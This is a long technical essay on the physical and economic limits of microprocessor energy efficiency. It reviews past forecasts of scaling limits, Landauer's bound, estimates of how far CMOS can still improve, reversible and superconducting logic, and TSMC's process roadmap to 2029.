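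The voltage forecasts explain much of the error in predicted speed. The ITRS projected that high-performance chips would go from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016. Moore said in 2003 that he suspected a limit at around one volt, but added that he had been wrong about many other limits. He was roughly right about this one, because leakage had already nearly stopped the fall in voltage. Since energy per switch depends on the square of the voltage, a chip at 1 volt uses (1 / 0.4)² ≈ 6 times as much energy per switch as it would at 0.4 volts.

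A more ambitious energy forecast also failed. A 1999 lecture slide, *Energy efficiency as a metric*, put the energy of one switching event at 10⁵ *kT* and predicted a fall to 10² *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, *kT* is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The lowest switching energy in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* is 0.1 femtojoules, which is still about 24,000 *kT*.

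### The 2011 forecast that energy would limit performance

By 2011 the clock-speed forecasts had failed, and Borkar and Chien based their own forecast in *The Future of Microprocessors* on energy. They assumed that each two-year generation would cut capacitance by 25 percent and voltage by 5 percent. Energy per switch would then fall to 0.75 × 0.95² ≈ 0.68 of its previous value each generation, a sevenfold reduction over the five generations from 2008 to 2018. On a fixed power budget, designers could use the saving to run three times as many logic transistors at twice the speed. Performance would then rise sixfold, but the industry expected a 30-fold gain.

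They were right that energy would be the main constraint, but even their modest assumptions were too optimistic. Clock speeds did not double, and efficiency improved more slowly than they expected. Six generations at the rate they assumed would have improved efficiency about tenfold, but Dally measured a threefold gain from smaller transistors in Nvidia's chips between 2012 and 2024.

Borkar and Chien also treated the power budget as essentially fixed, but buyers of AI chips have since accepted far higher power. They expected the largest gains to come from special-purpose circuits, which they said could be 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose ones for some tasks. AI chips have since specialized in this way, with matrix units and low-precision arithmetic. Borkar and Chien predicted both the limit and the main way around it, but overestimated how much smaller transistors would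 still contribute.

### Rising costs and research effort

In 1995, Moore worried more about money than about optics. A typical piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and he expected it to cost $12 million within a couple of years, a rise of about 27 percent a year over roughly 29 years. New factories already cost more than $2 billion. He concluded that finance would control the pace of progress.

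Predictions that progress would stop at a specific machine price failed, as did predictions of a smallest feature size. Moore recalled in 2003 that he had once thought a million-dollar machine would be prohibitively expensive. Laser Focus World's *Moore's Law thrives* (2003) noted that the idea of a $50 million EUV machine seemed to indicate the end of progress. EUV machines actually cost more than $120 million, according to *Works in Progress*, and manufacturers buy them. Manufacturers could afford more expensive machines because, as Moore explained, each machine also produced more, so the cost of a transistor kept falling.

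The cost of a transistor is the harder test. The 2001 ITRS forecast assumed that this cost would fall 29 percent a year, making a transistor about 170 times cheaper over 15 years. ITRS chose this rate because the industry's growth had depended on it, rather than deriving it from what factories could achieve. Multiple exposures made the target harder to meet because they added steps to every wafer. Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law is Dead* argues that the economics of lithography has slowed scaling since factories first needed double exposures.

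Research costs rose as well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compared the growth in transistor density with the research effort behind it, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about every ten years.

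The 1977 prediction of a limit on optics failed because thousands of engineers removed the limit, with budgets that grew every decade. A trend that needs ever more research lasts only as long as someone can pay for it. Moore calculated that if chip sales kept growing at their old rate, they would rise from 0.1 percent of world output in 1986 to 1 percent in about 2005 and 10 percent in about 2025. He concluded that sales growth had to slow, and it did. SPIE puts annual chip revenue at about $250 billion in 2008, roughly 0.4 percent of world output.

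### Whether past failures are evidence

People often argue that a new prediction of a limit will fail because earlier ones did. The table groups the main forecasts by subject.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size | Experts, 1977: optics stops near 1.4 µm | Passed by 1986 |
| Feature size | Moore, 1995: conventional optics stops at 0.18 µm | 90 nm in production by 2003 |
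| Feature size | ITRS, 2001: possible wall at 100 nm by 2003 | Passed |
| Transistor length | Meindl, 1995: about 100 nm | 35 nm gates by 2004 |
| Transistor density | Moore, 1975: doubling slows from one year to two | Right, and sooner than he expected |
| Clock speed | Intel, 2001: 20 GHz in about 2007 | 3 to 4 GHz |
| Clock speed | ITRS, 2001: 28.8 GHz by 2016 | 3 to 4 GHz |
| Voltage | ITRS, 2001: 0.4 volts by 2016 | Fall nearly stopped far above this |
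| Voltage | Moore, 2003: limit near 1 volt | Roughly right |
| Power | Gelsinger, 2001: old design path unsustainable | Right |
| Energy | Borkar and Chien, 2011: energy limits performance | Right, though too hopeful about transistors |
| Cost | Press, 2003: $50 million machine seems the end of the line | Passed |

The argument that past predictions of limits were wrong holds for feature size but not for power and voltage. It seems stronger than it is because people remember the predictions that failed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, for example, retells the premature predictions that optical lithography would end. People come to see the limits that did arrive as ordinary facts about computers rather than as predictions that came true.

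Moore's 1975 forecast is the clearest case of a correct prediction of a limit, though hardly anyone counts it as one. Chips had been doubling their component count every year. Moore calculated that about half of the progress came from larger chips and finer lines, and he credited the rest to "cleverness", such as squeezing out unused space between components. The newest memory chips had no unused space left, so he predicted that in about five years doubling would slow to every two years. It slowed immediately. "I changed the slope in 1975 and nobody cared," he said in 2003. The slower rate is now known simply as Moore's law.

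An unbroken record of failed predictions is good evidence that forecasters were too confident, but weak evidence about any particular limit. If a trend ends only once, every prediction that it would end sooner will have failed by then, so we would see the same record halfway through the trend and the day before it stopped.

It is more useful to check whether anyone can change the numbers a predicted limit depends on. The Rayleigh criterion has held throughout, but the 1977 limit failed because engineers could improve lens size, resist quality and the required depth of focus. Better manufacturing, however, cannot change the temperature that leakage depends on or make atoms smaller. *Moore's Law is Dead, says Gordon Moore* reports Moore's 2005 prediction that transistors would reach this fundamental limit of atomic size in 10 to 20 years.

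The distinction is less clear in practice. Henderson found that the experts of 1977 also believed they were describing a limit of physics, because they had stopped noticing their assumptions about lenses and factories. A real physical limit may also apply to only one method. For example, factories got past the 36 nm limit by exposing a wafer several times.

The past predictions most relevant to operations per joule are the warnings about power and voltage limits, which proved right. But Nvidia achieved its 1,250-fold efficiency gain after chips had reached those limits, and very little of it came from smaller transistors.

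## The physical limit for conventional transistors

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 before reaching physical limits, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency kept rising 40 percent a year from the H100's release in 2022, it would reach that range between about 2034 and 2043. The estimate covers only arithmetic and assumes switches that use far less energy than today's best transistors. Reversible and superconducting circuits could in principle use even less, but nobody has yet built either at the scale of an AI chip.

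### The least heat for erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information must produce heat. The argument has four steps.

1. A bit of unknown value has two possible states. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the bit's entropy is *k* ln 2.
2. Erasing the bit sets it to 0, whatever it held before. Only one state remains, and the entropy is *k* ln 1 = 0.
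3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2.
4. Heat flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by heat / *T*. The heat must therefore be at least *kT* ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary logic routinely erases information. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* gives the AND gate as an example. Its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the gate receives 2 bits of information and passes on 0.81, so it must release at least 1.19 × *kT* ln 2 of heat. Real chips use far more energy than this minimum. At its peak, the H100 uses 0.7 pJ for one 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 250 million bits at the Landauer limit.

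### Why reliable switching costs more

An energy barrier holds a switch in its state, but random thermal motion sometimes carries the switch across. The probability of such an error is about *e* to the power −*E*/*kT*, where *E* is the height of the barrier. At *E* = *kT* ln 2 the probability is one half, so the switch's state is random. Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury, in *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic*, calculate that a circuit with 300 million devices and a 0.1 percent chance of failure needs a barrier of about 25 *kT*.

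An AI chip needs a higher energy barrier. If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each of its 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, the chip makes about 5 × 10²⁶ switches a year. Keeping the expected number of errors below one a year would take a barrier of about 61 *kT*. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) sets the practical floor at about 100 *kT*, or 0.4 attojoules (aJ, 10⁻¹⁸ joules).

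Reliability therefore explains a factor of roughly 100. Most of the remaining gap comes from how much charge each switch moves. Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury analyze a 45 nm circuit, measuring its voltage in units of *kT* per electron, or about 26 millivolts. Tolerating noise takes 10 units, switching within a picosecond takes 28, and leakage and manufacturing variation bring the total to 42, or about 1.1 volts. If a single electron carried the signal, the switch would use 42 *kT*. But each gate has to charge the next one, and even the smallest inverter (a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) needs about 800 electrons to do this. That raises the energy to about 33,000 *kT*, and the average wiring attached to a gate raises it to 1.2 million *kT*.

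| Switching event | Multiples of *kT* | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.7 | 0.003 aJ |
| Switching reliably | 100 | 0.4 aJ |
| Newest transistor, without wiring | 7,000 to 12,000 | 30 to 50 aJ |
| Smallest inverter at 45 nm | 33,000 | 140 aJ |
| The same inverter with average wiring | 1,200,000 | 5,000 aJ |

Mamaluy and colleagues obtained the figure for the newest transistor by simulating a gate-all-around design, in which the gate surrounds the channel.

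### The model of transistors and wires

Ho and colleagues add up the energy of the transistors and wires that one operation uses:

*E* = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

*Q* is the energy of one transistor switch and *N* is the number of switches per operation. Each switch also charges a wire of average length *L*, with capacitance *C* per unit of length, to voltage *V*. The second term is the energy used to charge all these wires, which is *CV*² per unit of length.

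To estimate *N*, Ho and colleagues start from a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. It needs 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 because designers can merge some parts. About a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches. The maximum of 3,000 allows for control circuits, because the H100 seems to use about ten times as many transistors as its multipliers alone need.

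| Parameter | Today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per switch | 30 to 50 aJ | 0.03 to 1 aJ |
| *N*, switches per 4-bit operation | not estimated | 30 to 3,000 |
| *C*, wire capacitance | 2 picofarads per cm | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm |
| *L*, wire length per switch | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| *V*, supply voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

When every parameter is set to the geometric midpoint of its range, the transistors use 52 aJ per 4-bit FLOP and the wires use 55 aJ. The total of 107 aJ corresponds to about 9 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP/J.

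Ho and colleagues then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, treating each doubling within a range as equally likely. They also allowed for some parameters rising and falling together. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. This is about half the figure from the middle values because a bad draw can make either term very large, while a good draw for one term cannot bring the total below the other term.

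A multiplier's energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the paper divides its 4-bit limit by 16 to get a 16-bit limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The estimate's standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5, so the published range of 50 to 1,000 times covers about one standard deviation on either side. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the limit has about a one in three chance of lying outside that range, even if every parameter range is correct.

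### How many years of progress remain

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the time to reach the limit is ln(headroom) / ln(1 + growth rate), where headroom is the factor of improvement remaining. A 200-fold improvement at 40 percent a year would take ln 200 / ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years.

The most efficient chip in the comparisons above is the B300 of August 2025. At 1,400 watts it performs 1.79 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP/J, which reduces the remaining improvement factors from 50, 200 and 1,000 to about 40, 160 and 790. The table also includes two slower growth rates, 26 percent a year from Stanford HAI's 2026 report and 8 percent a year from the improvement between the H100 and the B300 at 16 bits.

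| Limit, relative to the H100 | From the H100 at 40% | From the B300 at 40% | From the B300 at 26% | From the B300 at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 12 years | 11 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| 200 times | 16 years | 15 years | 22 years | 66 years |
| 1,000 times | 21 years | 20 years | 29 years | 87 years |

Starting from the B300 delays the dates at 40 percent growth by roughly two years, to about 2036, 2040 and 2045, because the chip improved more slowly than the trend. A more efficient 2026 chip would reduce each figure in that column by one year for every 40 percent gain in efficiency. The growth rate affects the dates more than the choice of limit does. At 8 percent a year, chips would not reach even the lowest of the three limits until the 2070s.

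### Testing the assumptions

Voltage affects the wire term most because the term depends on its square. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but Ho and colleagues reject this figure because the transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. They cite circuit studies that put the most efficient voltage near 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits run so slowly that the energy leaked during each operation outweighs the saving from the lower voltage. Other researchers think a practical chip needs 0.5 volts, 0.2 to limit leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current. A chip at very low voltage also runs slowly, so it performs more operations per joule but fewer per second and per dollar.

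The transistor term contains a stronger assumption about voltage. In a real transistor, *Q* is *CV*², where *C* is the gate's capacitance, but Ho and colleagues set the range of *Q* separately. Mamaluy and colleagues calculate a gate capacitance of 64 attofarads for the newest transistor. This gate would have to run at 0.125 volts to use 1 aJ, the least favourable value in the model. At 0.5 volts it would use 16 aJ. With 300 switches per operation, a 4-bit FLOP would then use about 5 femtojoules (fJ), including the wires. That is 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, only 20 times what the B300 achieves at 4 bits. Reaching a factor of 200 again would require much smaller gates, a much lower voltage or a circuit with almost no overhead.

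Wire length has a similar problem. The lower end of the range assumes a gate 0.5 nm long, about the size of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal. The upper end comes from an industry roadmap, which projects that the spacing between gates will shrink only from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037. On that schedule, wires would stay near the upper end for at least another decade. Wire capacitance has hardly changed since 2007, and the roadmap projects no improvement.

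**Precision** affects how much the B300 could still improve. The estimated limits are about 160 times its current efficiency at 16 bits and 470 times at 4 bits. The gap is wider at 4 bits because the chip performs only 5.6 times as many operations per joule as at 16 bits, while the square rule predicts a 16-fold gain for arithmetic alone.

Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the formula because they calculate that 80 billion modern transistors would waste only about 0.01 watts through it, compared with 520 watts for the same number of older transistors leaking 10 nanoamperes each. But if designers lowered the threshold by 0.3 volts and ran the chip at 0.3 volts, the modern transistors would leak about 27 watts, given the 100-fold rise per 0.16 volts described earlier. All of the H100's arithmetic would need only 3.4 watts at the estimated limit. So even if leakage is negligible at today's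 voltages, it is probably significant at the voltages the model requires.

The model's biggest omission is memory, because it includes only the wires within the arithmetic circuits. At the 16-bit limit, one multiplication and addition would take about 7 fJ. Reading the weight from HBM4, at the 6.7 pJ per bit given earlier, takes 107 pJ, or 15,000 times as much. The limit on arithmetic therefore hardly matters for a chip that answers one user at a time.

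### Later estimates

Katti and colleagues are much more pessimistic, putting the floor for CMOS at around 100 fJ per operation. They cite Ho and colleagues as one of their sources, although the central estimate from Ho and colleagues' model is 3.4 fJ at 16 bits and 0.2 fJ at 4 bits. The B300 already performs 4-bit operations at 100 fJ each, so 100 fJ cannot be the floor for every precision. At 16 bits, that floor would leave room to improve on the B300's efficiency by a factor of less than 6.

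Mamaluy and colleagues also doubt that better digital switches will be enough. They want hardware that uses 1 to 100 fJ per operation, and they find that even the most efficient 8-bit digital multiply-add barely reaches the upper end of that range, because it consists of thousands of switching events and their wiring. The model of Ho and colleagues implies about 1.7 fJ for the same calculation, some 60 times less. The estimates differ mainly because Mamaluy and colleagues start from existing circuits, while Ho and colleagues start from what thermodynamics allows. The second approach shows that physics permits a switch below 1 aJ, but not how to manufacture one. For the next decade, the lower estimates of how much efficiency can still improve seem the safer guide.

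Mamaluy and colleagues also say their target is 100 to 10,000 times below the 10 to 100 pJ that today's systems use per operation. The H100 uses 0.7 pJ at its peak, so their baseline matches an H100 running at 0.7 to 7 percent utilisation. Much of the promised gain could come from keeping existing arithmetic circuits busy. Mamaluy and colleagues connect the target to a draft US Department of Energy roadmap with goals of a 100-fold improvement in one decade and a 1,000-fold improvement in two. The first goal requires an improvement of 58 percent a year and the second 41 percent, about the same as the trend Epoch AI reports.

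### Reversible logic

All these estimates assume that a chip throws away the energy stored on a wire each time the wire switches. Adiabatic circuits recover most of it by raising and lowering the voltage gradually. Suppose a constant current charges a capacitance *C* through a resistance *R* over a time *t*. The current is *CV*/*t*, so the heat is

(*CV*/*t*)² × *R* × *t* = *CV*² × (*RC*/*t*).

Suddenly charging a capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* turns ½*CV*² into heat. If the voltage instead ramps up over ten times *RC*, where *R* is the circuit's resistance, the loss is a fifth of that, and each doubling of the ramp time halves it again. Slower ramps stop saving energy when the extra leakage over the longer cycle cancels the gain.

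Gradual charging is not enough if the logic still discards information. *RENESIS* (2026) points out that an adiabatic gate that erases a bit has an energy loss different from *kT* ln 2. The circuit no longer has the information needed to lower the voltage gradually, so the stored charge escapes abruptly, as in an ordinary chip. Designers therefore replace AND gates with reversible ones, such as the Toffoli gate, which keeps both inputs and flips a third bit only if both are 1. There is no fundamental minimum to the heat such a gate produces, but the circuit needs extra wires, produces unneeded intermediate results, and has to run steps backwards to clear them. *RENESIS* is a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and checks whether the recovered energy exceeds this overhead.

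Reversible logic is also slow. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts power use to a quarter. Each operation uses half as much energy, and the chip performs half as many per second. Two slow chips can therefore do the work of one fast chip on half the electricity. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that cooler chips can also sit closer together, which saves space, materials and the time spent moving data. But the owner has to buy twice as many chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, a second chip would cost $30,000 and save about $1,500.

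The power supply has been the hardest part to build. It must recover energy from the chip and return it in the next cycle, usually using an inductor (a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field). DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked, but none led to a commercial product, which he attributes to energy loss in the inductors. Almost as much power flows in and out of a reversible chip as an ordinary one consumes, so losing even a small percentage wastes a lot of power. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which store more energy in less space. He estimates that one layer of them could supply a small controller for a quantum computer, but a reversible version of a GPU like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

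Vaire has come closest to a practical chip. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 Vaire's Ice River test chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. According to Vaire, Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. Earley told eeNews Europe that the 22 nm chip contains only simple logic, such as adders. That saving makes the chip about 1.4 times as efficient as a regular chip, while Vaire's long-term goal, also reported by eeNews Europe, is close to 4,000 times. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the company's early silicon as a proof of concept.

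### Superconducting logic and the cost of cooling

A superconductor carries current without resistance, so a signal can travel along a wire with almost no loss. Superconducting logic usually represents bits as tiny pulses of current or magnetic flux, and junctions between two superconductors act as the switches. Most such circuits work at about 4 kelvin, or −269°C.

Keeping a chip that cold takes energy. An ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin needs (300 − 4.2) / 4.2 ≈ 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin, so the total energy is about 71 times what the chip uses. Real refrigerators need considerably more. The Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin is lower than at room temperature by the same factor, so even ideal cooling uses as much energy as the lower limit saves. With cooling included, superconducting logic that erases bits can use less energy than today's transistors,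 but not less than the room-temperature Landauer limit.

The device that has come closest to the Landauer limit so far is a memory bit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) used a current to push a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current, between two resting places in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. When the current was strong enough to push the vortex across and back in every cycle, the lowest energy they measured per cycle was about four times the limit. Weaker currents moved the vortex across only occasionally, and the average energy per cycle fell below the limit. They did not erase a bit, because their method required a steady back-and-forth motion, but in their simulations the energy for erasure was within a factor of ten of the limit. The experiment ran at no more than 150 kilohertz, about 12,000 times slower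 than the H100's clock. At the most efficient site they tested, the energy rose about tenfold between 0.3 and 100 kilohertz.

Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that refrigeration considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Including the energy for ideal refrigeration, a cycle at four times the Landauer limit would take about 0.01 aJ, some 3,000 times less than the newest transistor uses to switch. The gain looks smaller for other superconducting devices. Fridman and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 1 aJ for creating a vortex in a junction at 4 kelvin. Ideal cooling raises the total to 71 aJ, more than the transistor uses, so logic built from such junctions would have to save energy in the wires.

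Superconducting circuits also take up more space. DeBenedictis's example manufacturing process cannot make inductor wires narrower than 800 nm. In September 2026, DIGITIMES's *Imec推進可擴展超導技術 實現3ML NbTiN電路、內連線縮至30奈米* reported that imec, a Belgian research centre, had made superconducting circuits with three metal layers and reduced the wires to 30 nm. On December 1, imec and the start-up Great Sky announced that they would develop proof-of-concept AI chips combining superconducting circuits with CMOS, according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*. These chips will use analog neural networks rather than digital logic. The announcement gives no figures for energy per operation or cooling.

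Cooling ordinary CMOS to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, is a less extreme option. Transistors leak far less current in the cold, so designers can lower the voltage. An ideal refrigerator needs only 2.9 joules of work to remove each joule of heat at this temperature. DeBenedictis cites a US defence research programme that aims for 25 times the performance per watt at 77 kelvin. If that target excludes the energy used for refrigeration, the gain after ideal cooling would be about sixfold.

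## New transistor structures, materials and stacking

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips, has announced process improvements through 2029 that would raise operations per joule by about 20 percent a year. That is half the annual growth that Epoch AI reports for complete chips. The improvements come from wrapping the gate around the transistor's channel, moving power wires to the back of the wafer and shrinking transistors a little further. Stacked memory and optical links also save energy, but only in moving data. Larger packages mostly put more silicon and heat in one place.

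### Gate-all-around transistors

A transistor leaks when its gate does not fully control the channel. In the flat transistors of Dennard's time, the gate lay on top of the channel, and current could slip past underneath. From about 2011 manufacturers stood the channel on edge as a thin fin and draped the gate over three of its sides. In the newest design the channel is a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. A factory makes it in four steps:

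1. It grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer.
2. It cuts the layers into narrow ridges and builds the two current terminals, the source and the drain, at the ends.
3. It dissolves the silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets hanging between the terminals.
4. It coats every sheet on all sides with an insulator and then with the metal that forms the gate.

Designers can make the sheets wide for speed or narrow for low power, whereas fins come only in whole numbers.

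Better gate control allows a lower threshold voltage for the same leakage, up to a limit. At room temperature, where *kT* per electron is 26 millivolts, cutting leakage tenfold means raising the threshold by at least 26 × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts, and a 100-fold cut takes at least 120 millivolts. In the older transistors that Horowitz and colleagues described, a 100-fold cut took about 160 millivolts. A perfect gate could lower their threshold voltage by a quarter, and fins have already achieved part of that reduction.

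TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* compares N2P, a 2 nm process with gate-all-around transistors, to N3E, a 3 nm process with fin transistors. An N2P chip uses 36 percent less power at the same speed or runs 18 percent faster at the same power, and customers can also choose a mix of the two. Part of the gain comes from changes other than the gate.

### Power from the back of the wafer

Until recently, all of a chip's wiring lay on top of the transistors, where power and signal wires shared limited space. Power wires have resistance, so they lose voltage in proportion to the current. A chip that draws 1,400 watts at 0.7 volts needs 2,000 amperes, so even a tiny resistance matters. The voltage drops most when many circuits switch at once. Designers set the supply voltage high enough for that worst case, so the circuits waste energy the rest of the time.

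With backside power delivery, the factory builds the transistors and signal wires as usual, turns the wafer over, grinds away most of the silicon and adds thick power wires from behind. If this let designers lower the supply from 0.75 to 0.70 volts, the *CV*² formula gives a saving of

1 − (0.70 / 0.75)² ≈ 13 percent.

The signal wires also gain space on the front and can take shorter routes.

AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* distinguishes three versions of backside power delivery. The oldest, from imec, connects the back of the wafer to power rails buried beside the transistors. The other two are Intel's PowerVia and TSMC's Super Power Rail. TSMC's version connects the power wires directly to the source and drain, as 李 explains in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*. It also leaves the front of the chip almost unchanged so that customers can reuse more of their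 designs.

Intel, the first to market with backside power, is already shipping chips that use it, made with its 18A process, according to Sean's *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (2026). TSMC says its first such process, A16, cuts power use by 15 to 20 percent compared with N2P. A16 suits large, hot chips best, and IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reports that only AI companies currently want it.

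### Transistors on top of transistors

A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks the two transistors of a CMOS pair, which sit side by side in today's chips. Intel and TSMC have both built working CFET inverters, but neither sells CFET chips. SemiWiki's *TSMC A16 Process Technology Wiki* lists CFETs only as a long-term step after A16. TSMC's processes through 2029 all use ordinary gate-all-around transistors, so CFETs are unlikely to reach its production lines before the 2030s.

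Stacking two transistors saves energy only by bringing circuits closer together, since it doesn't reduce the charge needed to switch either gate. If stacking halved a circuit's area, distances would shrink to √0.5 ≈ 0.71 of their former length. Mamaluy and colleagues attribute up to half of a digital chip's energy to wiring, so wires 29 percent shorter would save about 15 percent of the chip's energy. That is roughly what A16 gains from backside power, but the estimate is generous because real circuits never pack perfectly and the long wires across a chip shrink less.

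### The roadmap to 2029

In TSMC's process names, the number after an N is in nanometres and the number after an A is in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A16 follows N2. A final letter marks a variant. The table gives the company's stated gains and the production dates as of the end of November 2026. A dash means that the table has no figure, not that there was no gain.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Density | Volume production |
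|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | +30% | −55% | 3× (logic) | 2018 |
| N4P | N5 | +11% | – | – | 2023 |
| N3X | N3P | +5% | – | 9% less area at the same speed | 2025 |
| N2P | N3E | +18% | −36% | 1.15× | 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% | 1.07 to 1.10× | 2027 |
| N2X | N2P | +10% | – | – | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | +3 to 4% | −8 to 10% | 1.02 to 1.03× (logic) | 2028 |
| A14 | N2P | +14% | −23% | 1.2× | 2028 |
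| A13 | A14 | – | – | 6% less area | 2029 |
| A12 | N3P | – | 2.3× the energy efficiency | – | 2029 |

TSMC's first 2 nm process, N2, has been in volume production since the last quarter of 2025. TSMC usually quotes a larger power saving for A14, 25 to 30 percent, but that is relative to N2, which is slightly less efficient than N2P.

A16's date has caused confusion because TSMC separates readiness from production. In April, its deputy chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, said that A16 would be ready in 2026 but that volume production would begin in 2027, when customers wanted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). By late November, the company expected large-scale production to start around the end of the year and the first chip to follow about a year later, IT之家 reports. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, and its A16 GPU,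 Feynman, is expected in the second half of 2028, according to 快科技's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026). Data centres may therefore wait about two years after A16 is ready before they can run the GPU.

Density now improves far more slowly than power. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's chip density figures assume a mix of 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analog circuits. By that measure, N2P and A14 together give 1.15 × 1.2 ≈ 1.4 times the density of N3E, which entered production in late 2023. At this pace, density doubles in about ten years, compared with two under Moore's law. Operations per dollar may not improve at all. IT之家 mentions expected wafer price rises of up to 20 percent in 2027, and a 20 percent rise would cancel A14's entire density gain.

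An unexpected advance is also unlikely to speed up progress this decade. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that developing a process and bringing it to high volume takes five to seven years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026). *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that the next large step in lithography, EUV machines with bigger lenses, will reach TSMC's factories in 2030. Those lenses raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the Rayleigh criterion allows features 40 percent smaller.

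### Chiplets and larger packages

A lithography machine exposes at most about 850 square millimetres at once, an area engineers call a reticle, so a single chip, or die, cannot normally be larger. Manufacturers get round this limit by joining several smaller dies, called chiplets, in one package. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, the dies sit side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring, next to stacks of memory.

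TSMC is producing 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (TSMC, 2026). ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026) reports plans for up to 24 stacks in 2029. That year TSMC also plans to offer a 40-reticle package, which would take up most of a wafer.

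These packages raise operations per second much more than operations per joule. The B300 has two compute dies and draws 1,400 watts, so ten such dies would draw 7,000 watts. Moving data a few millimetres instead of across a circuit board saves some energy, but the arithmetic itself uses as much as before. The balance between memory and arithmetic could also get worse. The B300 has four memory stacks per compute die, while TSMC's 2028 package would have two, so each stack would have to be about twice as fast to keep the present ratio. HBM4 helps by doubling the number of data wires per stack to 2,048.

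Stacking dies face to face, which TSMC calls SoIC, improves efficiency more. IT之家's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Feynman GPU will probably use SoIC, and that it shortens signal paths and lowers power. At the 0.1 pJ per bit per millimetre that Borkar and Chien assumed, sending a bit 10 millimetres across a chip takes 1 pJ, and sending it 0.05 millimetres down to the die below takes 0.005 pJ. The circuits at each end add to both figures, and stacking saves this energy only for data that would otherwise have travelled the longer distance. Stacking also makes cooling harder, because one die's heat has to pass through the other. TSMC plans to stack A14 dies on each other in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as between stacked N2 dies.

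### Stacked memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thinned DRAM dies with thousands of vertical wires running through them. Its connection to the processor is short and wide, so reading from HBM uses only a third to a fifth as much energy as reading from conventional DRAM. HBM has saved AI chips more energy than any other stacking technique so far.

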